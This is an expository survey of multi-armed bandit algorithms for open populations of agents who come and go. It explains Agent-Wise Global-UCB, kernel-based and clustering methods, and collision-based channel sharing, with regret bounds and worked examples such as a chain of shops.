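In the chain of shops, the first three shops earn an average of 0.567 a day with layout A and 0.533 with layout B. If the fourth shop adopts these averages as its own estimates, its entry error is 0.367, because its true means are 0.2 with A and 0.9 with B and both estimates are off by that amount. The chain would estimate the total for all four shops at 2.27 a day with A and 2.13 with B, so it would keep A, although B earns 0.6 a day more.

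Mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent that knows nothing can keep its entry error to 0.5 or less by guessing 0.5 for every arm. An entry estimate is therefore informative only if its error is well below 0.5. The measure is also cautious, because it counts errors that would not mislead the group. For example, an agent that overestimates every arm by 0.3 has an entry error of 0.3, even though it ranks the arms correctly.

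### How Agent-Wise Global-UCB works

Xu's algorithm, Agent-Wise Global-UCB, keeps a separate record for each agent instead of pooling everyone's rewards. Each round has the following steps:

1. Newcomers report their entry estimates, with a bound on their entry error.
2. For each agent already present, and for each arm, the algorithm compares the entry error with the statistical uncertainty of the agent's own observed average. It uses the entry estimate until the observed average becomes the more certain of the two, and then switches.
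3. For each arm, the algorithm adds up the estimates of all agents and the remaining uncertainties of those already present. The result is the arm's index.
4. All agents pull the arm with the highest index, and each agent updates its own average for that arm.

The index leaves out newcomers' entry errors because each newcomer's error is the same for every arm. Including it would raise all the indices equally without changing the choice.

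Hoeffding's inequality supplies a suitable measure of statistical uncertainty. After n picks of an arm, it is

√(Λ / 2n), where Λ = log(2K m(m+1) n(n+1) / δ).

Here m is the agent's place in the order of arrival, and δ is the permitted probability that any true mean ever falls outside its range. Because the number of agents has no limit, the factor m(m+1) is needed to give each later agent a smaller share of δ and keep the total within δ.

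Suppose that δ is 0.05, the chain already knows the means of the first three shops, and the fourth shop's observed averages match its true means. When the fourth shop opens, the chain picks A, which has the higher estimated total. It keeps picking A for 58 days, while the shop's own average for A is less certain than its entry estimate. After 58 picks, that average's uncertainty falls to 0.366, just below the entry error of 0.367, so the algorithm replaces the entry estimate of 0.567 with the observed 0.2. This lowers A's index from 2.63 to 2.27, below B's 2.50, so the chain switches to B and stays with it. The delay reduces total reward by about 35.

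### Theorem 1: what each arrival can cost

Let L_m be the number of rounds that agent m stays after its entry round. Xu's Theorem 1 bounds total dynamic regret, with probability at least 1 − δ, by a constant times

Σ P_m + Σ min{L_m P_m, √(K L_m Λ_m)},

where both sums run over all agents who ever take part and Λ_m is a logarithmic factor like Λ above. We can treat the agents present at the start as entering in round 1.

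The proof extends the UCB argument for a single learner. If the algorithm picks the wrong arm, that arm's index must have exceeded its true total by enough to overtake the best arm's index. The loss in that round is therefore at most twice the combined uncertainty of all the agents about the arm they pulled.

The first sum is the regret from entry rounds. A newly arrived agent has no data of its own, so its uncertainty equals its full entry error.

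The second sum covers the rest of each stay. An agent's uncertainty never exceeds its entry error, so over L_m further rounds it adds up to at most L_m P_m. The uncertainty also shrinks as the agent learns from its own rewards. Adding up √(Λ / 2n) over the agent's picks of all K arms gives a total of about √(2K L_m Λ_m). The bound contains the smaller of these two totals because the algorithm switches to the observed averages when they become more certain.

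If the tenth agent to arrive has two arms and stays for 1,000 rounds, and δ = 0.05, the logarithmic factor is about 22.9. Learning from scratch then adds regret of √(2 × 2 × 1,000 × 22.9), or about 303. If the agent's entry error is 0.05, relying on the entry estimate for the whole stay adds at most 50, so the estimate is worth keeping. The agent's own average for an arm would become more certain than the entry estimate only after about 5,200 picks, far more than its stay allows. If the entry error is 0.5, relying on the estimate could add 500, so learning from scratch is better. The algorithm then switches to the agent's own average after 33 picks of an arm.

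Relying on an entry estimate causes as much regret as learning when the entry error is about 0.3. This threshold falls as stays get longer, because regret from relying on the estimate grows in proportion to L_m, while regret from learning grows only with its square root. With an entry error of 0.05, relying on the estimate causes less regret for stays of up to about 49,000 rounds.

Departures do not appear in the regret bound because, when an agent leaves, the algorithm drops that agent's record from the sums and already has estimates for everyone who remains. Turnover increases regret because of the newcomers who replace the departed agents.

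The bound also has no term for shared learning, because one agent's data cannot reduce uncertainty about another's rewards without a known relation between them. If the number of agents doubles while their entry errors and lengths of stay remain the same, the bound roughly doubles.

A fixed group of agents with different rewards can do much better over a long horizon than a group with turnover, because each agent has to learn only once. The 2025 paper *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits* proves a regret bound of order log T for a fixed group, which depends on how much the agents differ. In an open system with a constant rate of arrival and stays of fixed length, Theorem 1 gives a bound proportional to T unless newcomers' entry errors shrink over time. For example, if one agent arrives per round and stays for only that round, entry errors add up to about 2,000 over a million rounds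 if they fall as 1/√t, and to about 14 if they fall as 1/t.

### Theorem 2: why no algorithm can avoid these costs

Xu's Theorem 2 gives two hard instances, one for each sum in the upper bound. Both apply to every algorithm, including randomized ones.

The hard instance for entry rounds relies on newcomers whose rewards determine which arm is best. Suppose there are two arms and each round has one agent, who leaves when the round ends. The agent's entry estimate is 0.5 for both arms, but one arm, chosen by a fair coin flip for each agent, has a mean of 0.6, while the other has a mean of 0.5. The entry error is therefore 0.1. Any choice is wrong with probability one half and then loses 0.1, so the expected loss is 0.05 per round. The upper bound is twice the entry error, or 0.2 per round. Over T rounds, worst-case regret is between 0.05T and 0.2T, so it is linear for any algorithm.

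Each newcomer's coin is independent of all previous coins, so perfect records of past agents would not help, unlike in the earlier example of linear regret.

The hard instance for longer stays gives each agent its own block of rounds. A new coin flip decides which of two reward patterns applies in that block, and neither the agent's entry information nor anything that happened in earlier blocks helps to predict it. Rounds outside the blocks cost nothing. Xu proves that the expected regret is then at least

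(1/128) × Σ min{L_m P_m, √(K L_m)}.

This has the same form as the second sum in Theorem 1, apart from constants and the logarithmic factor. But the constants leave a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds. For the tenth agent with an entry error of 0.05, the lower bound is about 0.35 and the upper bound is about 100. Xu proves how regret grows in the worst case but reports no simulations, so we don't know how much a typical group would lose.

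### When the best arm stays the same

The hard instances depend on newcomers who keep changing the group's choice. In a large population, a newcomer will rarely change it. Xu's Assumption 1 describes a stable regime, in which one arm's average reward exceeds every other arm's by at least Δ from some round onwards, whoever enters or leaves.

The algorithm's estimates must also be precise enough to identify this arm. For each of the other arms, the total uncertainty across agents, including newcomers' entry errors, must stay at or below M_t Δ/4, an average of Δ/4 per agent. The burn-in time τ is the first round from which both the lead and this bound hold.

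By Theorem 3, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm picks the stable arm in every round from τ onwards. Suppose there are 3,800 agents and Δ is 0.1. The stable arm's true total is then at least 380 higher than any other arm's. The uncertainty about another arm is at most 95, and errors in the indices can reduce the lead by at most twice that, or 190, so the stable arm has the highest index. All regret comes from the rounds before τ. It is at most τ − 1 per agent, and the total is at most the sum of the numbers of agents present in those rounds.

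Xu also gives a sufficient condition for such a lead to arise. No agents leave, and each agent's mean rewards are an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Let Δ_0 be the best arm's lead in the average of that distribution. As the population grows, its average rewards approach those of the distribution, so the lead among the agents present approaches Δ_0. By Hoeffding's inequality, the lead stays above a smaller value Δ once the number of agents reaches about

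2 log(4KT/δ) / (Δ_0 − Δ)².

For two arms, a million rounds, Δ_0 = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Required lead Δ | Agents needed | Largest average uncertainty, Δ/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,700 | 0.0125 |
| 0.10 | 3,800 | 0.025 |
| 0.15 | 15,100 | 0.0375 |

Asking for a smaller lead reduces the number of agents needed but requires more accurate estimates. The number of agents rises quickly when the arms are close. With Δ_0 = 0.05 and Δ = 0.025, the group needs about 60,000 agents. A chain of shops is unlikely to reach even the smallest of these figures, but a large online platform could.

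When the conditions hold, the benefit is large. Suppose a group starts with 50 agents, three more join in each of a million rounds, and every entry error is 0.02. The group reaches 3,800 agents after about 1,250 rounds. Regret per agent is then at most about 1,250 over the million rounds, and total regret is at most about 2.4 million. Theorem 1 alone gives a bound of tens of billions on total regret, because it counts the uncertainty of all three million arriving agents, even though almost none of them could change the best arm.

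This example works only if entry errors are small. From τ onwards every agent pulls only the stable arm, so agents who arrive later never test the other arms, and their uncertainty about those arms stays at its entry level. As newcomers make up more of the population, the average uncertainty approaches the average entry error, which must therefore be below about Δ/4. With Δ = 0.1 this bound is 0.025, far below the 0.5 for an agent that knows nothing.

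A group could avoid this requirement by testing all the arms for a fixed period and then committing permanently to the one that performed best. If newcomers come from the same distribution, their entry estimates no longer matter once the group has chosen. But the group would never detect a later change in the distribution.

The averaging argument doesn't require a complete ban on departures. If agents leave for reasons unrelated to their rewards, those who remain are still a random sample, and the lead persists as long as enough of them are present. Departures that depend on rewards are a bigger problem. Suppose 2,800 of 4,000 agents prefer A by 0.5 and the other 1,200 prefer B by 0.5, so that A leads by 0.2 on average. If half of those who prefer A leave, its lead falls to about 0.04. This is below Δ = 0.1, so the stable regime has ended even though 2,600 agents remain.

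### Bounds on entry error

Agent-Wise Global-UCB needs both an entry estimate and a bound on that estimate's error. Suppose a newcomer's true means are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, but its entry estimates are 0.6 and 0.5. The estimate for B is off by 0.3, but the agent wrongly reports an error bound of 0.05. If it is the only agent, the algorithm gives A the higher index and keeps choosing A. The rewards from A match the estimate for A, so they don't expose the error for B. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent's expected reward is 200 lower than if the algorithm had always chosen B.

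An overestimate is easier to detect. If the agent had put A at 0.9 instead of 0.6, it would keep pulling A, and within about 150 rounds its own average would be too low to fit the reported bound. The algorithm could check for such contradictions, but this kind of check can't detect an underestimate of an arm that nobody pulls.

Inherited data cause the same difficulty for a single learner. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, study a learner that starts with old data whose reward distributions may differ from the current ones, as when a company uses American sales figures to launch a product in Singapore. They prove that, unless the learner has a bound on this difference, it cannot both beat ordinary UCB when the old data are accurate and do no worse than UCB when they are not.

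The proof compares two problems with identical old data, in which arm 1 looks better. Arm 1 is better in the first problem, by T^(−β) for some β between 0 and 1/2, but arm 2 is now slightly better in the second. To beat UCB on the first problem, a learner must test arm 2 less often than UCB would. It then has too few observations of arm 2 to detect when it faces the second problem, where its regret is at least of order T^(1−β), which is more than √T. Unlimited old data would not help, because the learner doesn't know whether the data still apply.

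A valid bound on the difference between the old and current means removes this obstacle. Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, calculates two upper confidence bounds for each arm and uses the lower one. The ordinary UCB score ignores the old data, while the pooled score combines old and new observations and adds an allowance for bias. Suppose an arm has 1,000 old observations and 100 new ones, the old and new averages agree, and the logarithmic term in the scores is 10. The ordinary score adds 0.45 to the average. If the bound on the difference is 0.02, the pooled score adds only 0.15, so the old data greatly reduce the need for exploration. If the bound is 0.5, the pooled score adds 0.59, so the algorithm uses the ordinary score and ignores the old data.

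MIN-UCB combines inherited and new data, whereas Xu's algorithm uses one or the other. Combining them could therefore help a newcomer whose entry estimate is about as uncertain as its own average, provided the newcomer knows how many observations the estimate is based on.

The obstacle remains when the goal is only to find the best arm, regardless of the reward lost along the way. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) proves a similar impossibility result for learners that must identify the best arm with a small probability of error. Its algorithm, LUCB-H, also takes a bound on each arm's bias as an input.

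In an open system, someone has to supply an entry-error bound for every newcomer. A chain might estimate one from its prediction errors for previous new shops, but this works only if the next shop resembles them. Xu's second method predicts a newcomer's rewards from those of similar agents, and relies on assumptions about similarity instead of entry-error bounds.

### Complete communication and a common arm

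Xu assumes that every agent present can communicate with every other in every round, which the agents need to calculate the same totals and choose the same arm. If 3,800 agents each sent a message to all the others, they would exchange about 14 million messages per round. A central server would need only 3,800 reports, but it would have to be available in every round. If some reports were missing, agents could calculate different indices and pull different arms.

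*Heterogeneous Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits* gives a logarithmic regret bound for agents that communicate over random networks, without requiring complete communication. Membership is fixed, so information that doesn't reach an agent in one round can reach it later. In an open system, a newcomer may leave before the rest of the group has received its entry estimates.

Using a common arm also reduces some agents' rewards, and Xu's definition of regret does not count this loss. In the population of 4,000 above, the 1,200 agents who prefer B each lose 0.5 per round by using A, for a total of 600 per round. Some of them may refuse to use A or leave.

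An agent that can choose its own arm could instead run UCB alone, with regret over L rounds of order √(KL), up to logarithmic factors, against its own best arm. Theorem 1 gives the same order for an agent with a poor entry estimate, but only against the arm that is best for the group. The guarantee is therefore more attractive than learning alone only if the agent values the group's reward or brings an accurate entry estimate.

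## Can data from departed agents help newcomers?

Agent-Wise Global-UCB drops an agent's record when the agent leaves. Keeping the record helps only if a newcomer's rewards are related to those of earlier agents, and in the hard instances of Theorem 2 they were not. Real agents often have more in common. They may belong to a few types, their rewards may follow the same formula applied to different features, or agents with similar descriptions may have similar rewards.

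### Workers of a few known types

In *Matching while Learning*, Johari, Kamble and Kanoria (2017) study a platform, such as Upwork or TaskRabbit, that assigns workers to jobs. Each worker belongs to one of a few types and leaves after L jobs. The platform knows how often each type succeeds at each kind of job, but not which type a newcomer is. Each kind of job is an arm, and its supply is limited.

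In the paper's main example, half the workers are experts and half are novices. There are enough easy jobs for 60% of the workers, and as many hard jobs. Both types do equally well at easy jobs, but experts do slightly worse at hard jobs and novices do much worse. The best plan gives easy jobs to all the novices and a fifth of the experts, and hard jobs to the other experts.

The platform accounts for scarcity through shadow prices. A job's shadow price is how much total payoff would rise with one more job of that kind. One more easy job would let an expert switch from a hard job and earn 0.1 more, so easy jobs have a shadow price of 0.1. Hard jobs are in surplus, so their shadow price is zero. The platform can subtract these prices from the payoffs and then choose a worker's next job using only that worker's history.

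After the prices are subtracted, an expert is equally valuable at either kind of job, so mistaking an expert for a novice does little harm, whereas mistaking a novice for an expert loses 0.8 on every hard job the novice then does.

The policy, called DEEM, has three phases for each worker:

1. **Guessing.** The platform assigns random jobs until one type is at least log L times as likely as any other.
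2. **Confirmation.** It assigns jobs that distinguish this type from those with which confusion would be costly, choosing the mix that loses the least payoff for the evidence gained. It stops when the type is at least L times as likely as each of them.
3. **Exploitation.** It assigns only jobs that are best for this type after subtracting shadow prices. If several kinds are equally good, it divides the workers among them to match supply.

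The division in the last phase is essential because the easy jobs would run out if every expert took one. Johari and colleagues find that, with fixed prices and without this division, the loss generally does not shrink to zero, however long careers become.

"Matching While Learning" proves that no policy can have a loss per round below about C log L / L when career length L is large, and that its policy, DEEM, achieves this rate. The constant C depends on the success rates and on the supply of workers and jobs. If C is zero, DEEM's loss per round is at most of order log log L / L.

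C is positive when a type's best jobs cannot distinguish it from another type that should do different jobs. Suppose both types succeed at 60% of easy jobs, while experts succeed at 80% of hard jobs and novices at 10%. Experts should do hard jobs and novices easy ones, but only hard jobs distinguish the two. A novice loses 0.5 successes on average by doing a hard job instead of an easy one, and each hard job raises the log odds that the worker is a novice by about 1.15 on average. Reaching odds of L to 1 therefore reduces a novice's expected successes by about 0.5 log L / 1.15, or 0.44 log L. If L is the number of jobs in a career, that is about two successes over 100 jobs and three over 1,000. Experts avoid this loss because hard jobs are both informative and best for them.

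In the main example, C is zero. Easy jobs are good for both types, so a worker who looks like a novice can stay on them without further tests. Scarcity therefore affects both what the platform needs to learn and which jobs it can assign.

Data from earlier workers help by showing what types exist and how each performs. Each newcomer must still reveal its type, so total loss grows in proportion to T when careers have a fixed length. An agent that knows nothing on arrival also has a loss of order log L when the gaps are fixed, but with a larger multiplier. In the last example, the standard UCB bound for such an agent over 1,000 jobs is about 110, while a novice under DEEM has a loss of about three.

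### Learning the types from pilot users

A new platform has no table of user types, so *Clustered Bandits* (Bui, Johari and Mannor, 2012) builds one from pilot users. Every user stays for a fixed number of rounds and then leaves. The platform gives the pilots random arms, groups them by their average rewards, and treats each group's averages as a type to which later users may belong.

With more pilots, the estimated types are more likely to be accurate, but more users receive random arms. Bui and colleagues include both effects in their regret bound, but they assume a success rate for the grouping step instead of proving one.

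Their simulation shows why this step is difficult. It has 2,000 users who stay for 100 rounds each, two types and four arms. Each type has a different best arm, with a mean reward of 0.6, and its other arms have a mean of 0.5. With 40 pilots, choosing arms at random loses about 300 in total reward compared with always choosing the best arm. Each pilot tries each arm about 25 times, so the averages have a standard error of about 0.1, as large as the difference between the best arm and the others. Even so, using pilots produced less regret than running UCB separately for each user. Regrouping all users in every round worked particularly well, because the estimated types kept improving as new users arrived.

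### Clustering users by their behaviour

*Online Clustering of Bandits* (Gentile, Li and Zappella, 2014) does not use a pilot phase. Each item, such as a news article, has d known features, and each user has an unknown preference weight for each feature. The expected reward from an item is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the user's weight for that feature. Users in the same cluster have the same weights.

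The algorithm, CLUB, starts with a link between every pair of users. When a user visits, it takes the following steps:

1. It pools the data of everyone connected to the user, directly or through others.
2. It recommends the item with the highest upper confidence bound under the pooled data.
3. It uses the result to update the user's own estimated weights.
4. It deletes the user's links to anyone whose estimated weights differ by more than the two users' combined uncertainty.

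All users start in one cluster, which splits as evidence of different tastes builds up. Gentile and colleagues assume that there is a fixed set of n users, that one of them, chosen uniformly at random, visits in each round, and that the weights of different clusters are at least γ apart. The leading term of their regret bound grows as √T and depends on the number of clusters, G, instead of the number of users.

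Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Algorithm on Online Clustering of Bandits*, extend the analysis to users who visit at different rates. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound for CLUB is

d√(GT) + 1 / (p_min γ² λ³),

where p_min is the probability that the least frequent user visits in a given round, and λ measures how varied the items' features are. The first term would remain even if the clusters were known. The second is the cost of finding them, and is proportional to n when all users visit equally often.

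This loss depends on p_min because CLUB can place a user in a cluster only after enough visits. If 200 visits are enough and 1,000 users visit equally often, placing a user takes about 200,000 rounds. For a user who visits once in 100,000 rounds, it takes about 20 million. Until then, that user's data can distort recommendations for frequent visitors with different tastes. A user who leaves for good after five visits may never be in the right cluster.

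Li and colleagues' algorithm, SCLUB, removes a user from a cluster as soon as it detects a mismatch, and can merge clusters that look alike. Its bound does not contain p_min, but the proof assumes that users in the same cluster visit equally often. In tests on film and restaurant ratings, SCLUB outperformed CLUB by about 6% when users visited equally often and by about 15% when they did not. The proof is very conservative, requiring about five million visits from each user even with two features, γ = 0.5, the largest possible λ and an error probability of one in 100,000.

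Real services have far fewer visits to work with. Gentile and colleagues also tested CLUB on Yahoo news data with about 714,000 users, but kept only those who appeared at least 50 times in one test and 100 times in another. The larger of these groups had about 18,000 users. CLUB tended to outperform its competitors for these users, but the tests excluded the other 97%. On data from the music service Last.fm, CLUB did better than one shared model or a separate model for each user. On the bookmarking site Delicious, where tastes were more individual, separate models did better than CLUB.

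More recent algorithms still assume a fixed set of users. *Demystifying Online Clustering of Bandits* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds exploration to drop several unrealistic assumptions about the items, but it still assumes that a fixed set of users visits uniformly at random. The clustering term in its regret bound is also still proportional to the number of users. If one new user arrived every 100 rounds, a bound of this form would grow in proportion to T.

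### Predicting rewards from features

A newcomer who arrives with a useful description does not need to reveal its type through repeated visits. In the chain of shops, suppose that tourists make up 20% of customers at the first two shops, 40% at the third and 100% at the fourth. If x is the share of tourists, the mean rewards given earlier all fit two straight lines:

- layout A: 0.7 − 0.5x
- layout B: 0.4 + 0.5x

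The chain can predict from the first three shops alone that the fourth will earn 0.2 with A and 0.9 with B. The entry error falls from 0.367 to zero, and the chain can switch to B on the day the shop opens. The prediction would be just as accurate if the first three shops had already closed.

Xu gives this as one way to supply the entry estimates that Agent-Wise Global-UCB needs. The shared parameters here are the slope and intercept of each line, and newcomers' entry errors shrink as the estimates of these parameters improve.

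Predictions are less reliable for newcomers unlike any earlier agent. Extending a line through the estimates at x = 0.2 and x = 0.4 to x = 1 multiplies the error in the nearer estimate by four and the error in the farther one by three. If each estimate is off by 0.02, the prediction can be off by 0.14, or by much more if the true relation is curved.

### How the manifold method works

Xu's second method allows an agent's mean rewards to be a nonlinear function of its description, provided the function is smooth. Each agent m has a fixed description x_m, which the group sees when the agent enters. Each arm i has an unknown reward function f_i, and agent m's mean reward from that arm is f_i(x_m). The descriptions lie on a manifold, a space that may be curved, such as the surface of a sphere. Its dimension d is the number of independent directions in which agents can differ.

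The method measures the similarity of two agents with a kernel, a formula k(x, x′) that converts their descriptions into a number, typically close to 1 for nearly identical agents and close to 0 for very different ones. The choice of kernel determines how quickly rewards are expected to change as the description changes. Xu assumes that the group knows the right kernel and a limit S on the complexity of each reward function.

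In each round the method does the following:

1. **Fit a reward function for each arm.** Kernel ridge regression uses every reward ever observed from the arm, including those of departed agents. It chooses the function f that minimizes Σ (reward − f(x))² + ‖f‖². The second term penalizes complicated functions, which would otherwise fit the noise.
2. **Represent the current population.** The population embedding is the function Ψ_t(x) = Σ k(x, x_m), summed over the agents present. It is large where many agents have similar descriptions. An arrival adds one term and a departure removes one.
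3. **Estimate each arm's aggregate reward.** Combining the fitted function with the embedding gives the sum of the predicted rewards of everyone present.
4. **Measure the uncertainty of that sum.** Write W for the table of similarities between past observations of the arm, q for the list of similarities between the population and each observation, and c for the sum of similarities over all pairs of agents present, counting each agent with itself. The uncertainty σ is given by σ² = c − qᵀ(W + I)⁻¹q, where I is the identity matrix. The second term is the part that past data explain.
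5. **Choose an arm.** Everyone pulls the arm with the highest estimate plus βσ, where β is a confidence multiplier. The new rewards then join the data.

Suppose one agent is present and the only data are n observations from a departed agent whose similarity to it is s. The formula becomes

σ² = 1 − s² n / (n + 1).

With no data, σ is 1. After 100 observations, it falls to about 0.10 if the two agents have identical descriptions, but only to 0.61 if their similarity is 0.8. Even unlimited data from agents with a similarity of 0.8 would leave σ at 0.6, so the group still has to learn from agents more like the newcomer.

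Agent-Wise Global-UCB adds up the uncertainties of individual agents, which allows for all the errors being in the same direction. The manifold method calculates the uncertainty of the total, σ, directly. If 100 newcomers have no data and identical descriptions, σ is 100, the same as the sum of their individual uncertainties. If they instead have zero similarity to one another, σ is only 10, because the limit S prevents a reward function from being large for all of them at once.

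### Theorems 5 and 6: the regret of the manifold method

Xu's Theorem 5 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ 2β_T √(2 Γ_T H_T), where H_T = Σ M_t² / log(1 + M_t), summed over all rounds.

Γ_T is the information gain, which measures how much the group has learned about the reward functions from its observations. For each arm, it is half the logarithm of the determinant of I + W. A thousand observations of agents with identical descriptions give a gain of about 3.5, because later observations add little to what the group already knows. A thousand observations of unrelated agents give about 347, so a large gain means there was a lot to learn. The multiplier β_T also rises with the largest gain the kernel allows.

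H_T, the population path, depends only on how many agents are present in each round. Raising a constant population from 50 to 100 makes H_T about 3.4 times as large, so its square root rises by about 85%.

Arrivals and departures affect the population path only through M_t, so replacing every agent in every round would leave H_T the same. But under Theorem 2, such turnover could force linear regret. The manifold method avoids this because each newcomer's rewards must fit functions that the group has already been learning.

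Theorem 6 gives a growth rate for Matérn kernels, a family in which a parameter ν sets the smoothness of the reward functions. Higher values mean smoother functions. With a bounded population, regret is at most of order

K^(ν/(2ν+d)) × T^(1/2 + d/(2ν+d)),

up to logarithmic factors. The exponent of T is below one only if ν is greater than d/2. For d = 2 and ν = 5/2 it is 1/2 + 2/7, or about 0.79. Over a million rounds, T^0.79 is about 52,000 before rounding the exponent, compared with 1,000 for √T and a million for linear regret.

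| Dimension d | ν must exceed | Exponent of T when ν = 5/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |

The guarantee weakens quickly as descriptions of agents become more detailed. Agents who differ in 20 independent ways would need reward functions with ν above 10. Having many features is less of a problem if they vary together, since d counts only independent directions.

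The condition on ν is stricter when the population grows. If M_t grows in proportion to t, the total number of choices grows as T². The bound from Theorem 6 then grows more slowly than T² only if ν exceeds 3d/2. For d = 2, this means ν must exceed 3, so 5/2 is too small. These are upper bounds, so the method may do better.

### Parallel exploration

When everyone pulls the same arm, each round provides data about only that arm. Xu also considers a version in which some agents test other arms. The arm with the highest upper confidence bound is the leader. Any other arm whose upper bound reaches the leader's lower bound is a challenger, because it could still be the best. The algorithm assigns at most one agent to each challenger, choosing the agent-arm pairs that most reduce uncertainty about the aggregate rewards. The remaining agents, at least one in every round, pull the leader.

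Theorem 7 bounds the regret of this version by

2β_T √(2 Γ_T H′_T) + (2β_T + 1) E_T,

where E_T is the total number of exploratory choices. If e_t agents explore in round t, that round contributes (M_t − e_t)⁴ / (M_t² log(1 + M_t − e_t)) to H′_T. With 50 agents, of whom five explore, the contribution falls from about 636 to 428. If this happened in every round, the first term would be about 18% smaller for the same information gain. But E_T would be 5T, making the second term at least linear in T.

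Exploration therefore has to become rarer. Xu shows that if every exploratory choice must provide an information gain of at least η, E_T cannot exceed Γ_T/η. Lowering η allows more exploratory choices, including some from which the group learns little. Assigning more explorers in a round can also force the algorithm to use less informative pairs. Parallel exploration improves the bound only if the reduction in the first term exceeds the second, and the group generally cannot know this in advance.

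### The computing cost of keeping old data

Agent-Wise Global-UCB needs about K × M_t calculations per round, or 100 for two arms and 50 agents. The manifold method compares every new observation with all the old ones. In the worst case, it needs on the order of M_t N² calculations per round, where N is the number of observations so far.

With 50 agents, N reaches 50,000 after 1,000 rounds. If nearly all the observations are of one arm, the similarity table has about 2.5 billion entries and takes up about 20 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. After 10,000 rounds, it would take up about two terabytes. Xu describes the extra computation as the trade-off for keeping departed agents' observations useful. Parallel exploration does not change the order of growth of this computation when the number of arms is fixed.

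A program can store less data by keeping only an average and a count for each agent's observations of an arm, since those observations all share a description. The table for each arm then grows with the number of agents who have ever taken part. It would never exceed 50 rows for a fixed group of 50 agents, but it would keep growing with steady turnover.

Simpler structures need less storage. A linear model can summarize all past data for an arm in a d × d matrix and a vector of length d. DEEM needs only the success rates of each type and the results of current workers.

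### When descriptions are wrong, missing or misreported

The manifold method assumes that two agents with the same description have the same mean rewards. Suppose the fourth shop's description wrongly lists its share of tourists as 20% instead of 100%. The chain first predicts rewards of 0.6 with A and 0.5 with B for this shop, when the true means are 0.2 and 0.9. The shop's results then distort predictions for other shops. If the three shops listed at 20% each provide the same amount of data on both layouts, their average rewards are 0.47 with A and 0.63 with B. The chain would then recommend B to the next shop that really has 20% tourists, although A is better there.

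A missing feature has a similar effect. If rewards also depend on whether a school is nearby, two shops with the same share of tourists can have different expected rewards, and more data will not remove the error. A kernel that is too smooth can also make the method underestimate the uncertainty in its predictions. In all these cases, Theorem 5 no longer applies.

Agent-Wise Global-UCB limits the damage because each agent's rewards affect only that agent's estimates, but it still needs a valid bound on the entry error. Li and colleagues note that user features are often inaccurate or unavailable, which is a reason to cluster users by behaviour instead. However, such clustering requires repeated visits, which agents who stay briefly do not make.

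Agents may also have a reason to misreport. Before the fourth shop opens, the chain uses A, although the third shop earns 0.5 with A and would earn 0.6 with B. Suppose the chain is confident of its two lines and relies on the shares of tourists that shops report. If the third shop reports a share of 100% instead of 40%, the predicted totals become 1.4 for A and 1.9 for B, so the chain switches to B. The chain soon learns that the shop earns 0.6 with B, not 0.9, but this lowers B's total only to 1.6, which is still above 1.4. The chain therefore keeps using B and never tests the false prediction for A. The third shop gains 0.1 a day, while the chain as a whole loses 0.1.

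## What happens when agents compete for the same arms and cannot communicate?

Radio devices that compete for channels have to find the good channels and also spread out over them, whereas every shop in a chain can use the same layout. If the devices cannot communicate, each has to work out what the others are doing from its own rewards and collisions, which is harder when the others keep changing.

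### The collision model and its benchmark

*Concurrent bandits and cognitive radio networks* (Avner and Mannor, 2014) describes the usual example. Licensed users have priority on a set of radio channels, and other devices look for channels they leave free. The licensed users' habits change slowly, so each channel has a roughly constant success rate. The other devices come and go, have no central controller and do not know how many of them there are.

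As before, players who collide receive nothing. A player alone on an arm receives a random reward, and each arm's mean reward is the same for all players. There are never more players than arms. The benchmark for a round with M_t players is the sum of the M_t highest mean rewards. Regret is the expected gap between this benchmark and the players' combined reward, summed over all rounds.

Suppose four channels have mean rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The benchmark is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 for two players and 2.1 for three. In this model, turnover changes how many channels the group should use but never their order. The benchmark does not depend on who gets which channel, so the methods below require players to follow a common rule even when it leaves them with a worse one.

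Arrivals and departures cause different difficulties. Suppose two players have settled on the two best channels when a third enters and tries channels at random. Half of its picks collide with a settled player. The group's average reward per round falls from 1.6 to 1.4, while the benchmark rises to 2.1.

Now suppose three players hold the three best channels, and the one on the 0.9 channel leaves. The other two don't notice, because each sees only its own channel. They keep earning 1.2 per round against a benchmark of 1.6, so the group loses 0.4 per round until one of them happens to try the best channel again.

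### Signalling through collisions in a closed system

A fixed group of players can do well without a communication channel. In *SIC-MMAB* (Boursier and Perchet, 2018), players send each other messages by colliding on purpose. They first settle on separate arms and work out how many players there are, then alternate between exploring and reporting their results in binary. A player sends a 1 by picking the receiver's arm, which causes a collision, and a 0 by staying on its own arm.

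The messages take few rounds, so the regret from exploring is of the same order as for a centrally controlled group. This result contradicted two published lower bounds, under which the lack of central control had to multiply regret by the number of players. More recently, *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (2026) proved regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for a fixed group whose members cannot distinguish a collision from an ordinary zero reward, even if the arms do not have fixed means.

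But signalling works only if all players start together and stay to the end. Suppose a player reports five successes as the four bits 0101, and a newcomer pulls the receiver's arm during the first bit. The collision turns the 0 into a 1, so the receiver reads 1101, or 13. Departures also corrupt the messages. Silence means 0, so the others would record that the departed player had earned nothing. Boursier and Perchet call the assumption of a common start unrealistic for radio devices and argue that research should move to models with turnover.

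### Restarting on a shared clock

Liu, Liu and Zhao (2011), in *Decentralized Restless Bandit with Multiple Players and Unknown Dynamics*, had already remarked that players could join their scheme at different times and be absent for a while. Their regret bound, however, compares the players with a fixed number of best arms. Rosenski and colleagues were the first to prove a bound for players who both enter and leave. They start from a method for a fixed group, called Musical Chairs:

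1. **Learn.** Each player picks arms uniformly at random for T_0 rounds and ranks them by their average reward in rounds without a collision.
2. **Count.** Each player estimates the number of players from its own collisions. With n players and K arms, a player avoids a collision with probability (1 − 1/K)^(n−1). If a player on ten arms avoids collisions in about 66% of rounds, it concludes that there are five players.
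3. **Settle.** Each player picks at random among the n best arms until it has a round without a collision, then stays on that arm for good.

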